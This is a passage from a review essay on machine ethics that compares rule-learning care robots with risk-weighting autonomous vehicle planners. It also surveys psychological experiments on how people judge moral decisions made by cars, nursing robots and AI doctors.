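The ethicists disagreed with the system most often about reconsidering treatment, which was MedEthEx's original dilemma. The test was small, but the result is awkward because the Andersons had chosen medicine partly for how much its ethicists agree. They respond that people are unlikely to let a machine decide such a sensitive question, and that agreement was clearer in the three domains better suited to autonomous machines. They also hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

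The test also did not cover perception. The ethicists and the system worked from the same written descriptions, but a robot in a patient's home must work out for itself whether the patient has forgotten her medication, misunderstood what it is for or decided not to take it.

### A principle inside a robot

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, describe how a robot can use such a principle to choose its everyday actions. The program uses perceptions from the robot's sensors to fill in a table of duty scores for the available actions. It then applies the principle to select the ethically preferable action, which the robot carries out. Ethics has a larger role here than in an ethical governor, which intervenes only when a proposed action breaks a rule.

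Under this design, recharging is also an ethical choice. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) discusses the robot's duty to maintain itself, which may come first when nothing else is pressing but should give way if the user could come to great harm while it recharges. If two duties are so close that the robot runs out of time to decide between them, Michael Anderson would let it choose either.

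Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, put the program into NAO, a plastic humanoid that sold for about $9,000, according to the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values*. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018), the final account of the system, covers both a simulated robot and a real one. Running the principle on a physical robot shows that it can control a machine, but not that older people would find its choices acceptable. None of the four systems appears to have been tested with patients in a published trial.

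### Ethicists' values and patients' values

In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, the philosopher Misselhorn (2019) calls the Andersons' approach the most detailed and promising attempt at an ethical eldercare system, but finds three faults in it.

The first is that it relies on ethicists. Misselhorn doubts that ethics has experts in the way other fields do, and thinks a decision must be justified to the people it affects. In eldercare these are mainly the older people, their relatives and their carers, so designers should ask them what they value. But people sometimes lower their expectations to fit bad circumstances. For example, an old woman who feels useless may say she doesn't deserve much help. Misselhorn would deal with this by discussing people's answers with them, in interviews or focus groups, instead of handing the decision to experts.

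Susan Anderson gave a partial answer in the 2021 interview, though not to Misselhorn directly. She argues that people often behave unethically, so a machine should do better than copy their values. This is a good reason to reject some of what people want, but it is less convincing when two patients care about different things, such as privacy and safety, and neither is being unethical.

Misselhorn also finds the three duties too coarse. They don't separate physical health from mental well-being, and they leave out dignity, bodily integrity and the privacy of the robot's data. GenEth can add features like these if an ethicist enters cases that need them, so this criticism applies more to the earlier systems.

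The last fault is that the learned rules are the same for every patient. Misselhorn proposes a robot that first learns how its user ranks the relevant values by asking her to choose between imagined situations, and then adjusts as she comments on its decisions. A user who values her independence would be interrupted less often than one who fears a fall. As of 2019, nobody had built this system. The design would also be hard to use in a car, because a car's choices affect people who never had a chance to set its preferences. Misselhorn does not make that comparison, but does expect an autonomous vehicle to need a different approach from a care robot in the home.

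### How much the scores decide

A deeper worry is that whoever chooses the duties and fills in the scores has already settled the ethical question, and the program only does the arithmetic. In the antibiotic case, the advice can depend on a single score. Nallur describes what seems to be the same case but reports the opposite advice, that the nurse should try again because the patient may not foresee the consequences and his decision is therefore not fully autonomous. Both answers follow from MedEthEx's principle. The first rule favours accepting the refusal if accepting scores +2 on autonomy, and the third rule favours trying again if it scores +1. The hard moral question is whether a religious refusal is fully autonomous, and a person has to answer it before the program can run.

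The Andersons' later work reduces this problem. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) propose that a program learn the features, the duties and the principle itself through a dialogue with ethicists, as GenEth later did. An ethicist who gives inconsistent verdicts has to explain the difference, and anyone who disagrees with the machine can trace its choice back to particular cases. These are advantages over a hidden judgement, but people still supply the features and the verdicts. The program mainly keeps their judgements consistent and extends them to similar cases.

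Utilitarian philosophers have also challenged the choice of Ross's theory. They argue that the Andersons assume from the start which exceptions to a rule are needed, and that a version of utilitarianism gives the same answer about when a robot should override an elderly patient's autonomy. If so, choosing a theory may matter less in this domain than judging how much harm a missed tablet will do.

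### Safe machines or moral ones

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examine the usual reasons for building moral machines, such as preventing harm and winning public trust, and find none of them good enough. They argue that preventing harm requires safe machines, and that a machine can be safe without moral reasoning. A robot can also work in a hospital, where the moral stakes are high, without making moral decisions. On this view, a patient may need only a pill dispenser that calls a nurse after a missed dose. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that developers should not sell moral machines until someone offers better reasons for building them.

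The Andersons contributed to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen and colleagues, 2019). The contributors had different reasons for their work, but they agreed that the scientific study of moral machines has considerable value. In *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan wanted to replace the general argument with a narrower one about which machines suit which contexts and purposes.

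The pill dispenser's designer must choose how long it waits before calling the nurse, and in doing so weighs the patient's independence against her health. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can accept this because a person makes the choice in advance. An explicit ethical agent would have to do better than that preset choice in situations the designer did not foresee, for example by telling a confused refusal from a considered one. None of the Andersons' systems has been shown to do this with real patients, so the sceptics have the stronger case for now, at least on medication reminders.

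User tests are still hard to find, even among systems from 2025 and 2026. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* argues that robots helping people with mild cognitive impairment will need ethical guidance for tasks such as medication reminders and safety checks, but it is only a proposal.

ElliQ, a companion robot that resembles a desk lamp, already does some of the same work in people's homes. Berlinger (2026), in *Building a Companion*, reports that it can track a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell, but cannot access the user's financial data even if the user asks it to. That last restriction is a fixed limit of the kind Moor would expect in an implicit ethical agent, and the robot applies it without weighing duties.

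## Motion planners that weigh risk to road users

A car needs fixed limits too, like the one that keeps ElliQ out of its user's financial data, but it also has to make choices that those limits don't settle. Whenever the car passes a cyclist, its software has to choose a gap, and a wider gap may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. The motion planner makes this choice when it works out where the car should be over the next few seconds, and a controller turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can put ethics into the planner as rules that no path may break, or as penalties that it tries to keep low.

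### Rules, costs and a double yellow line

The vehicle controller in the Zürich survey came from Sarah Thornton, Selina Pan, Stephen Erlien and Christian Gerdes at Stanford University, who published it in 2017. Tolmeijer and colleagues class its ethics as configurable, meaning that the system can hold several ethical theories and the user chooses among them. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) translates these theories into mathematics, expressing deontological ethics as rules and consequentialism as costs, and using virtue ethics to help decide how much weight each goal should get.

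A cost function adds up penalties for things the planner should avoid. In a simple version, the planner predicts how far the car will stray from its intended path at several moments in the next few seconds, squares each distance and adds up the squares. It then adds a penalty for sudden changes in steering. Each part has a weight, and a heavier weight on steering changes makes the ride smoother but lets the car stray further from its path. The planner picks the steering commands with the lowest total, follows them for a moment and calculates again.

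The Stanford group preferred to treat collisions as a hard constraint. The planner discards every path that would hit another road user, however abruptly the car must steer to avoid it. An engineer could instead add up penalties for each path, with the penalty for hitting a pedestrian set, say, a million times higher than the one for a jerk of the wheel. But weights that far apart can make the calculation unstable, and adding them together obscures the fact that avoiding the collision should always come first.

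The group treated traffic laws more like costs, because human drivers do. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane on a road with a double yellow line. If the line is a hard constraint, the car stays stopped behind the van and lengthens the obstruction for everyone behind. If crossing the line has a cost instead, the car can go round while the other lane is empty, and the ban on collisions still stops it from pulling out in front of somebody. Thornton tested different design choices with an autonomous vehicle on this kind of obstructed road.

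Sometimes every path breaks a hard constraint, and the planner still has to do something. Engineers handle this with soft constraints, which normally hold but add a very large penalty when the planner can't satisfy them. Giving constraints different penalties sets their order of priority. The Stanford group put pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles next and objects last. The car has to recognise what kind of thing is in front of it, but doesn't have to estimate anyone's injuries. The group accepted that this order would sometimes give a worse result overall, for instance when sparing a pedestrian a minor injury causes a great deal of property damage.

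Vehicles with different jobs can have different priorities because the weights are adjustable. Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting behind the van adds 10 penalty points, while going round it adds 3 for extra steering plus some for crossing the line. A taxi gets 20 points for crossing, which makes the total for going round 23, so it waits. An ambulance on an emergency call gets only 2, for a total of 5, so it crosses, though neither vehicle will drive into an oncoming car.

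One vehicle must therefore follow a rule that another on the same road may break. This complicates Nallur's proposal for domain-specific ethics, because anyone defining ethical behaviour for road vehicles would still have to decide what each vehicle is for. A generalist could reply that the ambulance and the taxi follow the same principle, and act differently only because the ambulance has a patient who may die if it waits.

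Thornton also designed a speed controller for pedestrian crossings. A car can't see whether someone on the kerb intends to cross, so the software keeps an estimate of the probability that they do and uses it to choose how hard to brake or accelerate. Thornton did two rounds of value sensitive design, a method for turning the values of the people affected into engineering specifications, and tested the results with an experimental vehicle on a closed course.

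### Risk as probability times harm

A ban on collisions alone doesn't distinguish between passing a cyclist with a hand's width to spare and passing with a metre and a half. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, address this by scoring every path for the risk it poses to each person. Their planner, built at the Technical University of Munich, generates many candidate paths, groups them by how acceptable they are, and follows the lowest-cost path in the best available group. It replans at every time step.

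Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and the uncertainty around it. From these predictions, the planner calculates how likely the car is to hit each road user at each moment, and it keeps the highest risk along the car's path. Harm runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm.

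The harm estimate starts from the change in velocity that a collision would force on each party:

change in velocity of A = (mass of B ÷ combined mass of A and B) × closing speed

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle. Her velocity changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. An S-shaped curve then converts the change in velocity into a harm score, adjusted for the area of impact. The team fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists, using American crash records and the probability of a serious injury.

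The estimate leaves out property damage, age, gender and other personal characteristics. The team declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. Goodall (2014) shows in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* why the choice of inputs matters. If a car designed to minimise injury had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. This would give riders a reason not to wear helmets. The Munich estimate avoids this problem because it has no input for helmets.

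The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. The planner may choose a path above the maximum only when every path exceeds it, and it then considers risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time. The maximum can't be zero, because every journey carries some risk and the car would never move. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the figure for society to decide. They point out that authorities already set such limits implicitly through speed limits, which trade some safety for mobility.

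### Two ways past a cyclist

The following example uses invented figures for a car with one passenger. Path A passes close to a cyclist. Path B gives her more room but takes the car nearer to a barrier.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.0120 | 0.005 × 0.6 = 0.0030 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0100 |
| Total risk | 0.0122 | 0.0130 |
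| Largest individual risk | 0.0120 | 0.0100 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks path A, while one that minimises the largest individual risk picks path B. The total risk of the two paths differs by less than 7%, but on path A the cyclist bears 98% of it so that the passenger can be almost perfectly safe. Further measurement would not settle which path is better, because the planners use the same information and differ only in what they minimise.

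Geisslinger and colleagues think that no single rule is enough for a fair distribution, so their cost function combines four:

- **Bayes principle:** keep the average risk to all road users low, which amounts to minimising the total.
- **Equality:** keep the differences between people's risks small.
- **Maximin:** keep the greatest harm that anyone could suffer low, however improbable it is.
- **Responsibility:** give less weight to risks borne by people who helped to create them.

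Maximin compares the worst possible harm on each path and ignores its probability, so it differs from minimising the largest individual risk. In the cyclist example, the worst possible harm is 0.6 on both paths, so maximin can't distinguish between them. The average risk is 0.0061 on path A and 0.0065 on path B, so the Bayes principle slightly favours A. The difference between the two people's risks is 0.0118 on A and 0.0070 on B, so the equality principle favours B by much more. If all the principles have equal weight, and neither person is responsible for the danger, the planner takes path B. It would take path A only if the Bayes principle had more than twelve times the weight of equality.

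Equal weights can also produce a strange result. Suppose a path C passes as close to the cyclist as path A and as close to the barrier as path B, giving a risk of 0.0120 for the cyclist and 0.0100 for the passenger. Path C is worse than B for the cyclist and no better for the passenger. But because its two risks are nearly equal, its combined cost of average risk and inequality is 0.0130, against 0.0135 for path B. The planner therefore takes path C unless comfort or travel time changes the ranking.

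Philosophers call this problem levelling down, where a rule that values equality favours making one person worse off even though nobody gains. A designer can prevent it in the Munich formula by giving equality less than half the weight of the Bayes principle. Any weight above a twelfth would still favour path B over path A. Even weights that look neutral are therefore an ethical choice, and equal weights are a poor choice here.

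### Who is responsible for the danger

The responsibility principle has no counterpart in the Andersons' medical adviser. The Munich planner works out the area that each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a cyclist might collide with the car outside that area, for example by riding through a red light, the planner gives her risk less weight, but never zero. Drivers of motor vehicles also carry a small share of responsibility however well they behave, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. A car that hits another from behind is responsible because it had room to avoid the collision.

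Geisslinger and colleagues want to be fair to people who follow the rules and to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of autonomous cars just because they know the cars will stop. They concede that the software will sometimes misjudge people. A planner can hardly distinguish someone who runs into the road carelessly from someone who is fleeing danger.

This principle would be hard to accept in care, where a robot that took less trouble over a patient because she had caused her own fall would offend many people. The two systems also differ in which considerations they include, not only in the weights. MedEthEx left out justice altogether, while the Munich planner deals mainly with the fair distribution of burdens. One reason is that MedEthEx dealt with a single patient and her treatment, whereas a car's path can move risk from its passenger to a stranger.

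### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk.

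Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the team examined the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical planner put people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at significantly lower risk than the selfish one did. The risks to the car were similar under both. The team says the ethical planner shifts some risk from vulnerable road users to the car, and that this helps those road users more than it harms the car. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk, because collisions injure them more severely.

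The simulated accidents give weaker support. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the team attributes partly to inaccurate risk estimates and partly to the small number of accidents. The ethical planner reduced the risks it calculated for other people, but the test doesn't establish that it would injure fewer of them than a selfish planner.

The simulated traffic also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the team didn't test the responsibility principle and couldn't learn whether pedestrians would take advantage of a cautious car. The team gave all the other principles equal weight, as an example rather than a recommendation. In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich announced that the software would go on to road tests in its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

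### Learning the weights from votes

Geisslinger and colleagues say that a social consensus should determine the weights. The other car system in the Zürich survey offers one way of getting something like a consensus from a large number of people. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, who chose between two outcomes for a car whose brakes had failed. The system works in four steps:

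1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. The program learns a model of each person's preferences.
3. It averages the models into one.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, it applies the averaged model and picks the outcome with the highest score.

Each outcome has features such as whether those at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 types, including children, doctors and dogs. For each voter, the model assigns a weight to every feature and adds up the weighted features to score an outcome. It allows for inconsistency, so a higher score makes a choice more likely but not certain. For example, if a voter's model gives 0.5 points for each person saved, saving three people scores one point more than saving one, and the model predicts that she will save the three 84% of the time.

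The third step is needed because a car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for models of this kind, the option with the highest average score is an acceptable winner under most common voting rules. Designers can therefore avoid a difficult choice between rules, which can give different winners from the same votes.

However, one strong preference can outweigh a majority of weak ones. Suppose two voters each prefer the first of two outcomes by a score difference of 0.2, and a third prefers the second by 1. The average favours the second outcome by 0.2, so the car chooses it, although two of the three voters prefer the first. A full simulated vote gives the same answer, because a voter with a weak preference counts as almost half a vote for each side.

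Noothigattu and colleagues checked the averaging step by comparing the averaged model's choices with a simulated vote by the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little information, but the comparison didn't test whether the choices are ethically right or whether the individual models represent the voters well. In a separate test with artificial voters, the learned models produced the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100, whereas the real voters had made only about 14 each.

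The team acknowledges that some visitors may have been badly informed or rushed their answers, but it expects much of this noise to cancel out. A more serious limitation is that the dilemmas describe each outcome as certain, without probabilities or degrees of harm, so the system could not choose between paths A and B in the cyclist example, where nobody is sure to be hurt. It also considers gender and profession, which the team admits is contentious, whereas the Munich planner excludes personal characteristics.

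Some members of the team helped apply the method outside driving, to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons, and models built from their answers predicted choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A separate group surveyed 289 online workers about which kidney patients should have priority and used the answers to break ties between possible matches. These projects suggest that one procedure can serve several domains if designers replace the features and the voters each time. The Andersons took a similar approach with GenEth, but relied on ethicists instead of a vote.

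### The dispute over crash dilemmas

Critics object that crash dilemmas are too rare to guide the design of a car. Tolmeijer and colleagues write that runaway trolleys are very rare in ordinary life, and that in many domains people mostly agree about what a machine ought to do. Noothigattu and colleagues implicitly accept part of this, since they intend their system only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

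Gerdes, who supervised Thornton's work, sets the dilemmas aside for a different reason. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he believes the existing social contract around driving essentially solves the trolley problem for automated vehicles. Road users already owe one another a duty of care, and traffic law sets out much of what each may expect from the others. An engineer can then ask what a careful driver owes to the people nearby, without comparing the value of their lives.

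The usual reply is that a car distributes risk even when nobody is about to crash. Goodall argues that a fully automated vehicle must continuously decide how to allocate risk without human oversight. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the Munich university's ethics institute (IEAI), makes the same point about braking and following distances. Small differences in risk add up across a fleet. If passing with a narrower gap raised the probability of hitting a cyclist by one in a million, a company whose cars overtook cyclists ten million times a year could expect ten more collisions annually.

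This reply justifies research on risk, but not the dilemmas themselves. A person who says whether a car should hit a doctor or a dog hasn't said how much extra risk a passenger should accept to give a cyclist another half metre of space. Geisslinger and colleagues follow a European Commission expert group in treating the dilemma as a limiting case of risk management, in which all the probabilities are close to one. A planner designed only for dilemmas is no use on a normal journey, and one designed for ordinary driving will still have to act when a dilemma arises.

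### Newer planners and commercial cars

Later work has both extended the Munich approach and moved away from it. Soon after *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the planner, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) proposed a successor with a different prediction network. Better prediction matters ethically because every risk score depends on the planner's predictions of where people will go. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) combined accident risk with Ethical Valence Theory, which gives each road user a stronger or weaker moral claim on the car's behaviour.

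Some researchers have studied people's reasons for wanting a car to behave in a certain way. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) is about ordinary driving rather than crashes, and *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes a way to judge a car's possible paths against such reasons. In the Delft University of Technology dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) argues that designers need a way to identify whose reasons are relevant.

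Reasons can include concerns that a risk score leaves out. Suppose a car follows a cyclist for several minutes because the road has a solid centre line. The passenger may want to get to work, and the cyclist may feel harassed by the car, even if the probability of a collision hardly changes. Both might prefer the car to cross the line when the road ahead is clear. The Munich planner would count the passenger's delay as a mobility cost, but it has no term for the cyclist's discomfort.

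It is harder to tell whether commercial driverless cars use explicit ethical weights. WSJ's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) lists perception, classification, prediction and path planning among the functions that help autonomous vehicles avoid pedestrians. A car could have all of these whether its planner weighs each person's risk or has no explicit ethical term. By 2014 Google had programmed its self-driving cars to exceed the speed limit when that was safer, which trades legality against safety but doesn't set how much a passenger's risk counts against a cyclist's. Anyone can look up how the Munich planner makes that comparison because its code is open source, while outsiders studying a commercial fleet depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

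## Experiments on what people expect of cars and of nursing robots

Geisslinger and colleagues left it to society to decide how much risk a car may impose and how to weigh one person's risk against another's. Psychologists have been asking the public what it would want, usually by having people judge short invented stories. Questions about cars mostly concern whom a car should hit when it can't avoid a crash, while questions about nursing robots mostly concern what a robot should do when a patient refuses medicine.

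### The passenger or ten pedestrians

People approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but they don't want to buy one. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found this in six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. *Science* published the work in 2016.

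In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants said it was more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved. Participants were therefore considering, at least roughly, how many lives would be saved, and not simply putting pedestrians first.

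Their answers changed when the question was about their own car. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car out of 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 when participants considered which car to buy.

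Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Participants seemed to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each buyer has a reason to choose a car that protects its passengers. A government could require cars to minimise casualties, but participants disliked that too. In the fifth survey, average agreement with legal enforcement stayed below the midpoint of the scale. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

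The law might even cause more deaths than it prevented, because it could delay the adoption of safer cars. In an invented example, self-driving cars prevent 10,000 deaths a year once most people use them, and requiring them to minimise casualties prevents another 50 a year. If the requirement delays widespread use by one year, it takes 200 years to make up for the lives lost.

These surveys are weaker evidence of what people will do. Participants were judging cars that nobody could buy in 2015, and each story stated for certain who would die. A real buyer would see a price and a general safety record, and might never learn how the car handled such a rare case. Bonnefon and colleagues say the gap in buying intentions reflects public sentiment at the very beginning of a new issue and may not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also warns against drawing early conclusions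 from such surveys.

Some researchers have had people drive in a simulation, which is closer to real behaviour than answering a questionnaire. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put participants in a virtual car and gave them dilemmas, some of which involved sacrificing themselves. The drivers generally spared as many of the simulated people as they could. But they were in no physical danger, and the experiment didn't test whether people would buy a car that behaved as they had.

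### Forty million answers

The Moral Machine website, whose data Noothigattu and colleagues used for their voting system, collected 39.61 million decisions about unavoidable accidents from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used these decisions to compare moral preferences around the world. The scenarios varied nine factors. They set humans against pets, staying on course against swerving, passengers against pedestrians, more lives against fewer, men against women, the young against the old, people crossing legally against jaywalkers, the fit against the less fit, and people of high social status against those of low status.

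Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues also found three major clusters of countries. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster that included Japan and Saudi Arabia. Differences between countries correlated with their institutions and deep cultural traits.

Such differences make it hard to write one set of ethical rules for each domain. If people in Japan and Germany want different things from a car, knowing that the machine is a car isn't enough to decide how it should behave. The regional results need some caution, because the website's visitors were self-selected and not a random sample of any country.

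A more damaging criticism is that visitors had to choose one of two outcomes, so nobody could answer that the car should ignore a person's age or wealth. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this made visitors appear to want people treated unequally. When they revised the design in several studies, most participants wanted cars to treat human lives equally.

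A forced choice can mislead researchers about what people want. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people think a car should ignore age, and the other 30 want it to spare the young. If the only answers are to spare the younger person or the older one, and the 70 choose at random, about 35 of them will spare the younger. The younger person then gets about 65 votes out of 100, which looks like a clear preference for the young even though most people wanted the car to ignore age.

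Much of the data is still usable despite this criticism, since people may really want a car to save more lives rather than fewer. But the criticism weakens the case for using age, sex or social status in a car's software, which the Munich planner already leaves out.

Even if most visitors had sincerely wanted cars to spare the rich before the poor, that would not make it right. A manufacturer that followed the majority would still owe a justification to the people it put at greater risk, and the preference of most visitors to a website would be a poor justification.

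### How much safer than a person

People also demand more safety from a self-driving car than from a human driver. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) studied this demand in *How safe is safe enough*, using three preregistered experiments with 4,566 participants. They attribute it to two known biases: algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs well, and the better-than-average effect, which leads people to think they drive more safely than they do. The more safely participants believed they drove, the more safety they required of the car.

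Invented figures can illustrate the second bias. Suppose the average driver has ten crashes in a million trips, and a self-driving car has nine. A driver who believes she would have only five will see the car as almost twice as dangerous as her own driving. If she is actually average, she will turn down a car that would make her slightly safer.

Shariff and colleagues found these biases hard to overcome. They think that people may reject cars that would save lives, and that advocates of self-driving cars may be wrong to emphasize safety so much. But demanding extra safety isn't always a mistake, because a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars, not just one as with a human driver's fault. The experiments show that people set a high standard, but they don't settle whether regulators should adopt it.

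### A nurse ordered to use force

The main experiments on care robots come from a Finnish team. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, gave participants a story set in 2035, in which a patient refuses medication. A doctor has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, but the nurse's own information suggests the medication isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse, who is either a human or an advanced robot, then either medicates the patient by force or respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's action from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane.

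The team recruited 135 people at a public library for the first experiment. Participants rated a robot that used force about one point lower than a human nurse who did the same. They rated the robot and the human equally when each respected a patient's refusal.

The team then tried to explain this gap in three larger experiments:

- **Competence.** The story described the nurse as either skilled or prone to mistakes. Among 981 online participants, the robot that used force scored about 0.6 points lower than the human when both were skilled and 0.7 lower when both made mistakes.
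- **Luck.** The patient either died of a sudden illness the next day or stayed the same. The 267 participants disapproved more of any decision that a death followed, but the gap between robot and human remained in both versions.
- **The chain of command.** The doctor who gave the order was either a human or an AI. The 500 participants again judged the robot more harshly than the human only when it used force.

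These results make it unlikely that people object to the robot simply because they think it is clumsy. Oddly, participants in the competence experiment preferred that an error-prone human nurse follow the doctor's order, but had no such preference for an error-prone robot.

The team also interviewed 30 residents of care homes in southern Finland, whose average age was 80. An interviewer read them the version in which the robot uses force. Many residents were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. When the interviewer asked about a human nurse instead, some thought force would be worse because she would know what she was doing, while others said they could at least ask her for a reason. Two thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible, and many were adamant that the robot itself was not responsible.

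The experiments suggest that people think a robot should not force medicine on an unwilling patient when the medicine would help but isn't essential. They provide less evidence about cases where refusal is likely to be fatal, like the antibiotic case that MedEthEx's designers used.

The experiments also don't separate respect for the patient from disobedience to the doctor, because in every version the nurse could respect the patient only by disobeying the doctor. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have liked a robot that could question its orders. The last experiment gives this reading some support, because people approved of disobedience most when a robot nurse defied an AI doctor.

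Like the Moral Machine, the story also leaves out courses of action that many people might prefer. The nurse in the story either uses force or gives up, whereas the Andersons' eldercare robot could wait, remind the patient again or notify an overseer. The omission may matter, because in earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite, people's judgements of a care robot depended on whether it repeated a request or used force, and on how serious the patient's condition was.

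### Refusal without force

In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) adapted the Finnish story so that nobody used force. Their 524 participants, most of them from Brazil and Portugal, read about a human or robot carer who either accepted the patient's refusal or put the patient's health first. The carer also explained what the patient would gain by taking the medicine or lose by refusing it.

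Participants again found it more acceptable to respect the patient's autonomy. They saw a carer who did so as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy than one who put health first. Designers may therefore have to choose between a robot whose decisions people find more acceptable and one they would trust more with their medicine.

The human carer scored higher than the robot on moral responsibility and warmth, but the paper's abstract lists no such difference in how acceptable their decisions were. People may judge robots more harshly for using force than for disagreeing with a patient. But the comparison is indirect, because the teams worked in different countries and recruited participants differently. Soares and colleagues recruited theirs through social networks and acquaintances, and most were women.

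### Switching off life support

Laakasuo and his colleagues later studied passive euthanasia, in which a doctor lets a patient die by withdrawing life support. In eight experiments with 5,837 participants, people approved less of this decision when an AI doctor made it than when a human doctor did. The difference remained when the AI only recommended the decision. But when the decision was to keep life support on, people judged the human and the AI alike, according to a University of Turku statement, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans*.

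The pattern resembles that in the nursing experiments. People judged the machine more harshly than a human when it took a drastic step against the patient's wishes or without their consent, but judged the two similarly when they held back. This might mean that people don't want a medical machine to take drastic steps on its own authority.

A sea rescue case in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, which is outside medicine, doesn't fit that rule. Two drunk people have caused an accident that also endangers one innocent victim. People disapproved of a rescue robot that saved the two drunk people and left the innocent one, though saving two lives is hardly a drastic step. They accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. Participants seem to have expected the robot to consider who was to blame, much as the Munich planner is meant to under its responsibility principle, while leaving the human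 free to decide.

Soares and colleagues describe work by Malle and colleagues on a trolley dilemma, in which participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save four. They also blamed the robot more for doing nothing. In the sea rescue, by contrast, people objected when the robot saved the larger number.

People also react more harshly to machines than to humans on the road. In the first experiment reported in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants felt more anger and fear, and less sympathy, towards an AI driver than towards a human one. But *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* concludes that research has not reached a consistent view of how people judge AI's moral decisions. That seems right, since results vary with the dilemma and with whether researchers ask about blame,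 approval or emotion.

### Permission to decide in four domains

The closest thing to a comparison between domains is an earlier paper by two critics of the Moral Machine. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), ran nine studies covering driving, parole, medicine and the military. In most of them, participants read about a human or a machine that had to make a life-and-death decision or grant parole. They rated how appropriate it was for that human or machine to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five of the studies gave these averages:

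| Decision | Human | Machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
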